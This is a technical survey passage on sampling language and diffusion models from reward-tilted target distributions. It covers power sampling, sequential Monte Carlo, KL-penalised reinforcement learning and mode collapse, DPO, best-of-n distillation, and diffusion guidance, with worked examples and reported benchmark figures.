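*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a similar chain without a reward model. It targets the power distribution, which is proportional to p(y)^α with α > 1. This sharpens the base model by making probable texts even more probable. In the notation used so far, the power distribution is the target for the reward log p(y) at β = 1/(α − 1). It contains no information about human preferences beyond what the base model has learned, and it can improve reasoning only where the model tends to assign higher probability to correct solutions than to wrong ones.

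Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature of each next-token choice. Suppose a model begins with X 40% of the time and always continues in the same way, and begins with Y 60% of the time and then picks one of three equally likely endings. With α = 2, the power distribution weights X by 0.4² = 0.16 and Y by 3 · 0.2² = 0.12, so it begins with X 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling squares the first-token probabilities instead, giving weights of 0.16 and 0.36, so it begins with X only 31% of the time. The power distribution favours openings that lead to a single very probable text, but low-temperature sampling can't account for how an opening's probability is split among its continuations.

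Karan and Du build the text in blocks of 192 tokens to avoid starting from a bad long text. After adding each block, they run ten Metropolis–Hastings steps on everything written so far, with α = 4. Because they draw new endings from the base model at a low temperature, their acceptance rule must include the probabilities of both the old and new endings. The table below gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO row is again for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

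| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low-temperature sampling accounts for about three quarters of the gain on MATH500 and requires no extra computation. Power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as a single answer. Accuracy stopped rising at about ten steps per block, but the chain may not have reached its target distribution by then.

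The gains may not extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10.0%, the same as for standard sampling. On 30 problems from 2025, it rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the most probable token gave 13.3%. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text can be very probable under a language model, so the target distribution itself may cause the repetition, and a better sampler might produce more of it.

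### Choosing where to cut

Most later work on these chains tries to reduce the mixing time. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, observe that a solution contains a few decisions, such as the choice of a proof strategy, and many tokens that carry them out. A cut chosen uniformly at random usually falls among those tokens, so their method favours positions where the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, has just jumped.

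The cut's probability now depends on the text, so the acceptance rule has to include the probability of choosing the same cut in the new text divided by its probability in the old text. For uniform cuts, this factor is QAlign's length ratio. With this correction, the way cuts are chosen affects only the chain's speed, not its target distribution.

Zhou and colleagues prove a large gain in a simplified model where all solutions are about equally likely and entropy jumps exactly at decisions. For a fixed accuracy, the number of steps their chain needs is proportional to the number of decisions. With uniform cuts, the number of steps is at least proportional to the text's length divided by the position of the first decision. For a 3,000-token solution with five decisions, the first at token 10, these quantities are 5 and 300.

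Real entropy jumps are a rougher guide. When the researchers rewrote solutions from positions with large jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% for positions with small jumps. Their method was more accurate than uniform cuts in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but the gain was less than one percentage point in half of them. The largest gain was on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 79.0%. Sequential Monte Carlo reached 78.9% with the same model and benchmark.

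Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also use entropy to place the cuts. They skip blocks where the model is nearly certain and compare several new endings at uncertain points. For models that take images and text, *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) steers the proposals with retrieved examples.

Even with a better proposal, a Markov chain must run its steps one after another. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same power distribution with particles, which a computer can extend in parallel. It matched or exceeded the Markov chain's accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and ran 7 to 40 times faster. Sequential Monte Carlo therefore currently looks more practical for the power distribution. The comparison is less clear with a learned reward, because the particles then need value estimates.

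## Training a model to sample from the target distribution

The methods described so far leave the base model's weights unchanged and require extra computation for every output. Training instead adjusts the weights beforehand so that the model's ordinary outputs roughly follow the target distribution. Each later draw then takes no more computation than a draw from the base model. In the three-answer example at β = 1, rejection sampling takes about 15 draws per answer. If training used a million generated answers, it would save computation overall after about 72,000 uses, ignoring the computation for updating the weights.

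A drawback of training is that one network must produce the right distribution for every prompt, including prompts that never appeared in training, and an update that helps with one prompt can harm performance on another. Korbak and colleagues add that a language model may be unable to represent the target distribution. Drawing more outputs from the trained model doesn't reduce its bias, unless the user treats them as proposals for rejection sampling, as Eikema and colleagues did.

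### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises the objective J, which is the same as minimising KL(q ‖ π), where q is now the distribution of the model in training. Korbak and colleagues identify this as variational inference, a statistical technique that approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member of a family that is easy to sample from. A training step works roughly as follows:

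1. The current model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The program computes the penalised reward of each answer, r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)).
3. It subtracts the average and changes the weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

In the three-answer example, the penalised rewards start at 0, 1 and 3 because q starts equal to p. When q reaches the target, all three equal β log Z, which is 0.297, and there is nothing left to correct. The optimum is therefore the full target, including all its modes (distinct kinds of output that each hold a good share of the probability). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two bell curves, where a suitable reward makes the optimum exactly a chosen mixture of the two.

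Trained models nevertheless lose modes, as PPO seemed to in Zhao and colleagues' measurements. The textbook explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose a single bell curve, q, has to approximate a distribution with two separate peaks, π. Minimising KL(q ‖ π), the reverse KL, puts the curve on one peak, because the divergence becomes large if q often produces outputs that are rare under π. Minimising KL(π ‖ q), the forward KL, spreads the curve over both peaks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to reverse KL and proposes a training method that approximates forward KL instead.

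GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They repeated the bell-curve experiment. When they then replaced the curve with a distribution that can give each outcome any probability, both directions of the KL divergence recovered both peaks. Language models are much more flexible than a bell curve, so the direction alone is unlikely to explain their lost modes, though it can still matter when training stops before reaching the optimum.

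### How small samples lose modes

Each update uses only a few outputs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one kind of answer is missing from the group, the update can't reinforce it directly.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, isolated this effect in a toy model with 300 possible responses. There were two modes, each with 20 correct responses and about 48% of the initial probability. Correct responses had a reward of 1 and all others 0, so the exact target splits evenly between the modes. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 responses, one mode gradually displaced the other, and the imbalance was generally worse for smaller groups. In the limit of an infinitely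 large group, the modes stay equally probable.

A second experiment varied the size of one mode and used β = 0.01 or 0.05. The researchers called a mode under-sampled when a group contained, on average, fewer than one response from it. This happened within 1,000 steps in 92.4% of 900 runs, and only 2.6% of the affected runs recovered in the next 200 steps. The target gives the smaller mode at least 20% of the probability in every setting, which is above the under-sampling threshold of at most 12.5%, so the loss comes from sampling bias rather than from the target.

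*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes the feedback behind such losses. If two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 10%, the first appears six times as often and gets six times as much reinforcement, which widens the gap. A correct answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 7.7% of groups of eight samples. In the other groups, it tends to lose probability as the updates raise the probability of the correct answers that did appear.

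Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty, which opposes this drift only weakly when β is small. If a mode falls from 50% to 1% and β is 0.01, its penalised reward rises by only 0.039, while the rewards for correct and incorrect answers differ by 1. The increase also affects training only when the model samples an answer from that mode.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports that, by contrast, GRPO preserved both rewarded modes at any positive β in a toy problem with 100 outputs. The number of samples per update, which strongly affected Li and colleagues' results, may explain the difference.

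### When the target itself has one mode

Better sampling can't produce diversity that the target distribution lacks. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that developers often choose settings that make the target nearly unimodal, so that even perfect training would yield little variety.

The reason is the factor exp(r/β). At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In the three-answer example, even β = 0.1 makes an exact sampler return C in all but about two of every hundred million draws. The optimum gives every output a probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty therefore prevents collapse, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is no different from zero in practice.

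If one output has a higher reward and the other a higher base probability, exactly one value of β makes them equally likely. This value is 0.91 for B and C, and 0.67 for A and C. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a toy problem with two modes whose rewards were 0.75 and 1. The formula predicted that the preferred mode would change at β = 0.132, and in training it changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

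When all correct answers have the same reward, as is common in mathematics, β has no effect on their relative probabilities. If one correct solution is 15 times as likely as another under the base model, it is also 15 times as likely under the target. The target may therefore have little variety, but its correct answers are as varied as the base model's.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for both. Across many settings of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. The target distribution keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it explains these results only if that ratio was already extreme, and it can't explain any run that settled on 2. Random drift in small groups probably contributed.

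Their remedy changes the target. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) picks a good output z as an anchor and replaces the reward of every output y above a quality threshold with

r(z) + β log(p(z)/p(y)).

Multiplying p(y) by the exponential of this reward divided by β gives the same value, p(z) exp(r(z)/β), for every output y above the threshold, so these outputs are all equally likely under the new target. In the number-writing task, many runs with MARA produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. The method no longer uses the base model's probabilities to favour more natural outputs among the good ones, so it relies more on the reward being right.

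### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Training may also move towards a distribution other than the one its objective describes. The KL penalty is an average over all possible texts, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. For a sampled token with probability q under the model and p under the base model, they are

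K1 = log(q/p) and K3 = p/q − 1 − log(p/q).

Both estimates have the correct average, and K3 usually varies less. However, an unbiased estimate of the penalty can have a biased gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimate's value for each text and the probability of drawing that text, and common implementations account for only one of these effects. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts for the change in probability, while adding it to the loss and differentiating it accounts for the change in value.

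| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient; stable training | Gradient averages zero; training often unstable |
| K3 | Biased gradient; partial or complete collapse | Gradient of a token-level forward KL; stable training |

Putting the k1 estimate of the KL penalty in the loss has no effect on average. Its gradient is the gradient of log q, and the mean of that gradient over samples from q is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. The penalty the program displays looks sensible, but it adds only noise to the updates.

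K3 in the loss is the usual choice in GRPO. For an output chosen in a single step, its gradient is that of KL(p ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ p). As GX-Chen and colleagues show, the optimum then changes from p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z to

β p(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-answer example at β = 1, Λ is about 3.015, and A, B and C get probabilities of 0.298, 0.045 and 0.657. C is more than four times as likely as under the intended target, although β and the rewards are the same. This calculation ignores another feature of standard GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. With the penalty in the loss, that division multiplies the effective β by the standard deviation, so β differs from prompt to prompt.

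Shah and colleagues trained two language models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. At β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by a relative 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. These results favour the correct gradient, but they measure accuracy and don't show which model was closer to its target.

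None of the four versions has the correct gradient when an older copy of the model generates the training outputs, a common way to keep many processors busy. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still made such training more stable than without a penalty.

### Learning from a fixed set of pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids sampling during training. At the target, r(y) equals β log(π(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the trained model q in place of π. Z cancels because both outputs answer the same prompt. The loss for a preferred output y₁ and a rejected output y₂ is

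−log σ(β log(q(y₁)/p(y₁)) − β log(q(y₂)/p(y₂))).

If the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and cover all outputs, the distribution that minimizes the loss with unlimited data is the same as the target of reinforcement learning with a perfectly fitted reward model.

The pairs cause a different kind of bias. Suppose people in the three-answer example compare only A with B. The loss is lowest when B is 0.272 times as likely as A, which is the correct ratio, but it doesn't depend on how likely C is. With that ratio, a model that never writes C has the same loss as one that writes C 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning would detect the second model's error, because the model would keep writing C and the program would keep scoring it.

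A second problem arises when each pair has only one label. The loss then has no minimum, as with a reward model whose labellers always agree. For any β, it keeps falling towards zero as the rejected output's probability approaches zero. In practice, early stopping and weights shared between examples limit how far that probability falls, so the amount of training partly determines the result that β is supposed to control.

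### Matching the target directly

Distributional policy gradients minimise the forward KL, KL(π ‖ q). The ideal update raises the log-probability of exact samples from the target. Because these are unavailable, the algorithm samples outputs from the current model and weights each by an estimate of π(y)/q(y). Korbak and colleagues report that generative distributional control, a method of this type, performs comparably to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They attribute the success of both to matching a distribution, because maximising reward without a penalty leads to degenerate text.

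Forward KL discourages the model from omitting anything the target contains, but its estimates depend on rare samples. At the start of training in the three-answer example, the weights are 0.74 for A, 2.0 for B and 14.9 for C. With 16 outputs per batch, 85% of batches contain no C, and estimates of Z from those batches are also too low. Go and colleagues extended the method in 2023 to f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of the KL divergence and the total variation distance. The target minimises all of these if the model can represent it, but they penalise different errors when the fit is imperfect.

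GFlowNets, or generative flow networks, learn to produce each output with probability proportional to a given positive number, which here is p(y) exp(r(y)/β). One common loss is the square of

log Ẑ + log q(y) − log p(y) − r(y)/β,

where log Ẑ is a number that the program learns along with the weights. It is zero for every output only when Ẑ equals Z and q equals π. This is the condition that all penalised rewards are equal, written as a loss. The training outputs can come from anywhere, including a store of good texts that the model has stopped writing, so this approach can restore a lost mode. If they come only from the current model, the average gradient points in the same direction as that of the reverse KL, and rare modes are just as easy to miss.

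*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues a related aim by dividing each reward by the outcome's probability. An outcome that appears half as often then gets twice as much reinforcement each time it appears, which offsets the advantage of common outcomes. For two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 3, training settles at probabilities of 25% and 75%. Adding a KL penalty gives a compromise between these probabilities and the base model's, and this compromise generally differs from the tilted target.

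### Fine-tuning on selected outputs

The simplest approach is to generate many outputs, keep the good ones and train the model to imitate them. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret methods of this kind, such as RAFT and STaR, as approximately minimising the forward KL from a filtered distribution. The selection rule determines that distribution. Keeping every output that scores above a threshold gives the base model's distribution restricted to those outputs, and keeping the best of each batch gives the best-of-n distribution.

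Meta used repeated rounds of best-of-n selection and fine-tuning for its Llama 2 chat models. Repetition makes the selection stronger. If the model imitates best-of-4 perfectly in each round, two rounds give best-of-16 and four give best-of-256. In the three-answer example, C's probability rises from 3.9% after one round to 92% after four. Similarly, k rounds of soft selection with weights exp(r/β) have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. To keep the original target, a developer must therefore keep sampling from the original base model or correct for the earlier rounds.

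Statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) uses rejection sampling with a reward model to choose outputs that approximately follow the target distribution. It then forms preference pairs from these outputs and trains the model on them with a loss like DPO's. This improves the coverage of the pairs, but the rejection step has the usual difficulties with an unknown maximum reward and rare outputs.

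Other methods distil best-of-n into a single model. BoNBoN (Gui and colleagues) trains the model to imitate the best output in each batch and adds a preference loss on the best and worst outputs. BOND (Google DeepMind, 2024) minimises a mixture of forward and reverse KL from the best-of-n distribution. Both methods need only one draw per answer, but even a perfectly distilled model would sample from the best-of-n distribution, which differs from the usual target.

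The next table shows the distribution each approach would produce in the three-answer example, given a perfectly flexible model and unlimited, fully representative data.

| Training method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with the correct KL penalty, DPO, forward KL or GFlowNet, β = 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 |
| RL with K3 in the loss, β = 1, undivided rewards | 0.298 | 0.045 | 0.657 |
| Imitation of outputs with a reward of at least 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
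| Distilled best-of-4 | 0.656 | 0.305 | 0.039 |

Selection can also amplify small biases in the model. The self-distillation method in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* uses the model's own correct answers as examples for a teacher, which then reinforces similar answers. In the toy problem with two equally rewarded modes, the method collapsed at every β to whichever mode was slightly more likely under the base model.

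A developer who plans to apply best-of-n after training may want a more varied model than the usual objective gives. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, show this with an example where outputs y are between 0 and 1 and two rewards conflict, 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². Ordinary training for the average of the two always produces 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both rewards. If the user will pick the better of two outputs by one of these rewards, the best model draws y uniformly, and the average reward after selection is 0.83. When the user picks from more outputs, the optimal model concentrates near 0 and 1.

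### Rewards that depend on the whole group

Correct sampling is a property of many outputs, so a natural idea is to reward a group of outputs for matching a distribution. In *Sample What You Say* (September 2026), Arabi, Smith and Yadav analysed this idea for prompts that state a distribution explicitly, such as that of a biased coin. Their target is the stated distribution instead of one tilted by a learned reward, but they train with the same group-based algorithm.

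Giving every answer in a group the same score fails in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average leaves zero for all of them. Comparing several groups avoids this but introduces a bias. For example, if a coin should land heads 0.5% of the time and each group has 64 flips, the total variation distance between a group's frequencies and the target averages 0.0073 for a model with exactly the right probability, but only 0.005 for a model that never says heads. Training to minimize this distance therefore favors the model that never says heads, because even a perfect sampler can't reproduce the target in every small group.

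Arabi and colleagues instead give each answer its own reward, which is twice the difference between the answer's target probability and its frequency among the other members of the group. Counting the answer itself would add a push towards fewer outcomes. Before GRPO subtracts the group mean, the average update points exactly in the direction that reduces the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities.

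Subtracting the group's mean reward brings back a small push towards concentration, with weight 1/G for a group of G answers. If the model can represent any distribution, this moves the optimum by at most 1/(G − 2) in total variation, which is 0.016 for groups of 64 and 0.167 for groups of eight. This happens because each answer's reward depends on the other answers. If each answer's reward were fixed, subtracting the mean would only multiply the average update by (G − 1)/G, without changing its direction.

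In the experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct initially gave heads a probability of 0.678 for the 0.5% coin. Training reduced this to 0.041, which is still about eight times the correct value. On 100 targets from families of distributions absent from training, the median total variation distance after training was 0.38 higher than a perfect sampler's. The bias in the objective is far too small to explain this gap, so most of the remaining error must come from imperfect training and imperfect generalisation to new prompts.

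### Measured losses of diversity

Results on language models are less dramatic than those on the toy problems. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model and tested it on creative questions. In the table below, RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO, and the reward comes from a second reward model that was not used in training.

| Model | Reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
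|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA with forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GRPO reduced the variety of meaning by 12% but increased the variety of word sequences by 20%. The number of distinct kinds of answer changed by much less than the standard error of about 0.25. Diversity can therefore rise or fall in the same experiment, depending on the measure.

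For mathematics, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If training makes a model repeat one approach, pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls for larger k. Li and colleagues found this pattern on some tests but not on average. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, GRPO raised mean pass@1 across six benchmarks from 20.9% to 24.8% and mean pass@8 from 44.2% to 45.4%. On GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, pass@8 fell from 77.6% to 75.5%.

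They also tested a way to preserve modes. Before training, their method draws 128 base-model answers to each of 7,500 problems and stores a varied selection of the correct ones. During training, it reinforces a stored answer only if it has become less likely than under the base model. Mean pass@8 for the same model rose to 46.9%, with pass@1 at 24.9%. Building the store requires generating 960,000 answers, and the method can protect only approaches that appear among them.

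Lochab and colleagues instead penalise uneven probabilities among correct answers. Their method increased pass@64 by up to 10 percentage points on a set of difficult competition problems. Like MARA, it changes the target, because the tilted distribution would keep the base model's proportions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept declining during training without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training problems.

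None of these measures is a distance from the target, so a fall in diversity may reflect either sampling bias or accurate sampling from a narrow target. The test is cleaner when all correct answers receive the same reward, because the target then keeps the base model's proportions among them and any change in those proportions must come from training.

### Training for a single prompt

Test-time training updates the weights while the system works on one problem. The training has to be repeated for each new problem, but the network no longer has to fit every prompt. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, used reinforcement learning this way.

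Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (June 2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, ask when such updates can reduce the work of sampling. They assume that the sampler can query value estimates that are within a constant factor of the truth for partial texts and exact for complete ones. Backtracking and sequential Monte Carlo then need roughly H² queries for a text of H tokens, whereas H queries are enough if all the values are exact. In their first theorem, they prove that no method can do much better than H² in general, because any algorithm that comes within a total variation distance of 0.1 of every such target needs at least on the order of H²/log² H queries.

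The second theorem describes an exception. The sampler can use fewer than quadratically many queries if it knows in advance that the target belongs to a class of distributions whose size grows more slowly than exp(H²). What it learns about one part of the text then rules out members of the class, which gives it information about the rest. The researchers propose this as a model of test-time training, in which the network's architecture restricts the possible targets.

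The restriction is demanding, because H² is only one million for 1,000 tokens, while the natural logarithm of the number of possible settings for a network with a billion 16-bit weights is about 11 billion. This comparison is rough because the theorem concerns growth with length, but it suggests that the result applies more naturally to updating a small number of weights than to retraining a whole network. The first theorem's lower bound still holds for some known classes with sizes of up to roughly exp(H⁴), so knowing the class does not help if it is too large. The theory concerns the number of queries to the value estimates and does not show that gradient updates to a real language model achieve the same reduction.

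## Images and other outputs of diffusion models

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, up to the point where nothing recognisable is left, and a network learns to predict the clean image from the noisy one. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, typically in 25 to 100 steps. Each step changes the whole picture, whereas a language model builds its output piece by piece. A reward model for images tilts the distribution p of finished images into a target distribution π with the same formula as for text.

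A very noisy image could have come from many clean ones. The network is trained to minimize average squared error, so it predicts the mean of those clean images, weighted by how probable each one is. Early in generation, this prediction is blurry. The reward model scores finished images, so it can't directly score a half-denoised one. The value of a half-denoised image depends on which finished images the sampler would produce from it, and how often.

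### The exact correction

Let xₜ be an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σₜ, and let pₜ be the density of such noisy images under the base model. At each step the sampler uses the score, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ), which points in the direction where pₜ increases fastest. The score equals the predicted clean image minus xₜ, divided by σₜ².

If one adds the same noise to images from the target distribution, their density is pₜ(xₜ) · V(xₜ)/Z. Here V(xₜ) is the value function from the section on token-level guidance, with a noisy image in place of a partial text: the average of exp(r/β) over the clean images that the base model could produce from xₜ. Taking the logarithm and differentiating removes Z and gives

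∇ log πₜ(xₜ) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log V(xₜ).

Denoising with this corrected score samples from the target, apart from the error of using finitely many steps. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, note that V is generally intractable. They rewrite the correction as the difference between two averages of the possible clean images, divided by σₜ². The first average weights each image by exp(r/β), and the second is the ordinary predicted clean image. The correction therefore pulls the prediction towards the high-reward images that are still possible.

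### Scoring the predicted image

The common shortcut is to score the predicted clean image x̂ and use r(x̂)/β in place of log V(xₜ). This takes one call to the reward model, but it exponentiates the reward of the average image, whereas V averages the exponentiated rewards of the possible clean images.

Suppose a base model produces only two images for a prompt, a plain one with probability 0.9 and reward 0, and a good one with probability 0.1 and reward 3. At β = 1, the target produces the good image 69.1% of the time. Suppose also that the reward of a blend is proportional to the good image's share of it, so a blend with 10% of the good image scores 0.3. The table compares the two corrections at three stages of denoising. The last two columns give the push towards the good image, in units of the difference between the images divided by σₜ².

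| Chance of ending at the good image | log V | Shortcut | Exact push | Shortcut push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 2.36 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 2.90 | 2.70 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The shortcut pushes less than half as hard as it should while the good image is unlikely, and almost three times too hard once it is nearly certain. For a sampler that takes many small steps and adds fresh noise at each, the result has an exact formula. If the good image has base probability p₁ and a reward advantage of R, the shortcut produces it with probability

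[1 − exp(−2p₁R/β)] / [1 − exp(−2R/β)].

In the example this is 45.2% instead of 69.1%. At β = 0.5 it is 69.9% instead of 97.8%. When the two images are equally likely to begin with, the early and late errors happen to cancel and the formula gives the correct target, so a test on two equal modes would not reveal the problem.

Real reward models may score blends lower. If the half-and-half blend scores 0.5 instead of 1.5, with a smooth dip on either side, the good image's share at β = 1 falls to 22%, although the rewards of the two real images haven't changed.

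V can be estimated more accurately. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) suggest finishing each noisy image several times and averaging exp(r) over the results. This takes the average at the right step, after computing exp(r), but it requires extra denoising, and a few completions can easily miss the good outcome. For the first row of the table, four completions are all plain 66% of the time, and the estimate of log V is then 0. They also suggest training a network to predict exp(r) from the noisy image.

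Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, work out how accurate such a network has to be. For an ordinary reward with a range of R and T denoising steps, their bound on the total variation distance from the target is

exp(R/β) · √T · ε / (2β),

where ε limits the root-mean-square error of the estimates of β log V. With R = 3, β = 1 and 100 steps, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.001. The number of training samples grows roughly as 1/ε². The proof assumes that the true values lie within the class of functions that the regression can fit, and that the sampler draws exactly from each reweighted denoising step. Practical samplers choose among a few candidates at each step, and the theorem does not cover the error this adds.

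The work focuses on a different target, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, drew cats with a reward for images that compress well. The average reward was −96.0 for the base model, −73.0 for ordinary value-guided sampling and −67.1 for the risk-averse version. In the low-reward tail, the averages were −123.4, −89.7 and −78.4. The risk-averse sampler can score higher on both measures because its target is different and may lie further from the base model. The experiment compared rewards and did not measure distance from either target.

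### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues' method, Feynman–Kac steering, applies sequential Monte Carlo to denoising. It denoises several images in parallel and, at a few steps, copies the promising ones and drops the others. The resampling weights, called potentials, can take various forms as long as their product over the run equals exp(r/β). One potential rewards a rise in the predicted image's score since the previous check, and another uses the highest predicted score so far. The last weight contains the true reward of the finished image and compensates for the earlier weights.

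The shortcut therefore does less harm here than in gradient guidance. As with text, poor intermediate scores only increase the number of particles the method needs to get close to the target.

The published experiments used few particles. Singhal and colleagues used four, with β = 0.1, to steer Stable Diffusion 2.1 by ImageReward, a model of human preferences between images. On GenEval, which tests whether an image matches its prompt, single images scored 0.510, best-of-4 scored 0.617 and steering scored 0.629. Most of the improvement thus came from having four images to choose from. Single images from SDXL, a model about three times as large, scored 0.557. The steering score is for the best of the four particles, so the comparison measures how well the method searches for high rewards, not how closely it follows the target distribution. Singhal and colleagues report that ImageReward ranges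 from −2 to 2, so at β = 0.1, exp(r/β) can vary by a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Four particles are unlikely to represent such a target.

The method needs no gradient of the reward, so it also works for outputs other than images. Some diffusion models generate text by refining a whole passage at once. Steering one of these models with eight particles raised the share of toxic outputs from 0.3% to 64.7%. Such steering is useful for finding failures before release. *SteerX* (2025) applies the same potentials to three-dimensional scenes and scenes that change over time.

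*Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and can turn noise into an output without adding more randomness. Without added randomness, copies of a particle stay identical, so resampling can only select among the original starting points. The paper also describes steps that add noise, which let the copies diverge.

Kim and colleagues steer particles instead of copying them. At selected steps, their best-of-n guidance scores every particle's predicted clean image and pulls the other particles towards the best one. The pull has the form of the exact correction, except that the best prediction replaces the reward-weighted average. They prove that a sample-based estimate of the correction approaches this pull as the reward's strength grows without bound, or equivalently as β approaches zero. Like ordinary best-of-n, the method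 has no fixed target at a finite β, and guiding at more steps only pushes the particles harder.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four images per prompt, best-of-n guidance raised the average ImageReward from −0.001 to 0.506 and the generation time from 7.1 to 8.1 seconds. LiDAR, an earlier method that generates extra images to estimate the correction, reached 0.384 in 13.4 seconds. In a test with 100 denoising steps, the best of four images scored 0.742 with plain best-of-n, 0.826 with sequential Monte Carlo and 0.894 with best-of-n guidance. In the same test on SDXL, sequential Monte Carlo scored slightly higher than best-of-n guidance, at 1.264 against 1.259.

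### Choosing the starting noise

All these methods begin with ordinary Gaussian noise and apply the reward afterwards. Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, argue that this is often too late. The strength of the reward's gradient in their sampler is proportional to the randomness of each denoising step, which shrinks towards zero as the image becomes clear. They therefore spend half of the computation on finding good starting points, which they draw from a distribution proportional to

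(Gaussian density of the noise) · exp(r(x̂)/β),

where x̂ is the clean image that the network predicts from that noise.

They sample the starting points with a Markov chain. Langevin methods, the usual choice, move the current point a small distance in the direction that raises the log density and add fresh noise. However, the starting noise for FLUX, the image generator in their experiments, has 65,536 dimensions, and with that many, Langevin sampling with a Metropolis–Hastings acceptance step (MALA) rejects nearly every move unless the steps are tiny. Dropping the acceptance step (ULA) means every move is accepted, but the chain then settles on a slightly wrong distribution.

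Ψ-Sampler instead proposes

x′ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) · (z + (√s/2) · ∇r(x̂)/β),

where z is fresh Gaussian noise, s is the step size and ρ = (1 − s/4)/(1 + s/4). Without the reward term, this formula turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise in any number of dimensions, so the acceptance step only has to correct for the reward. The researchers could use a step size of 0.5, compared with 0.05 for MALA, and each proposal then kept 78% of the old noise.

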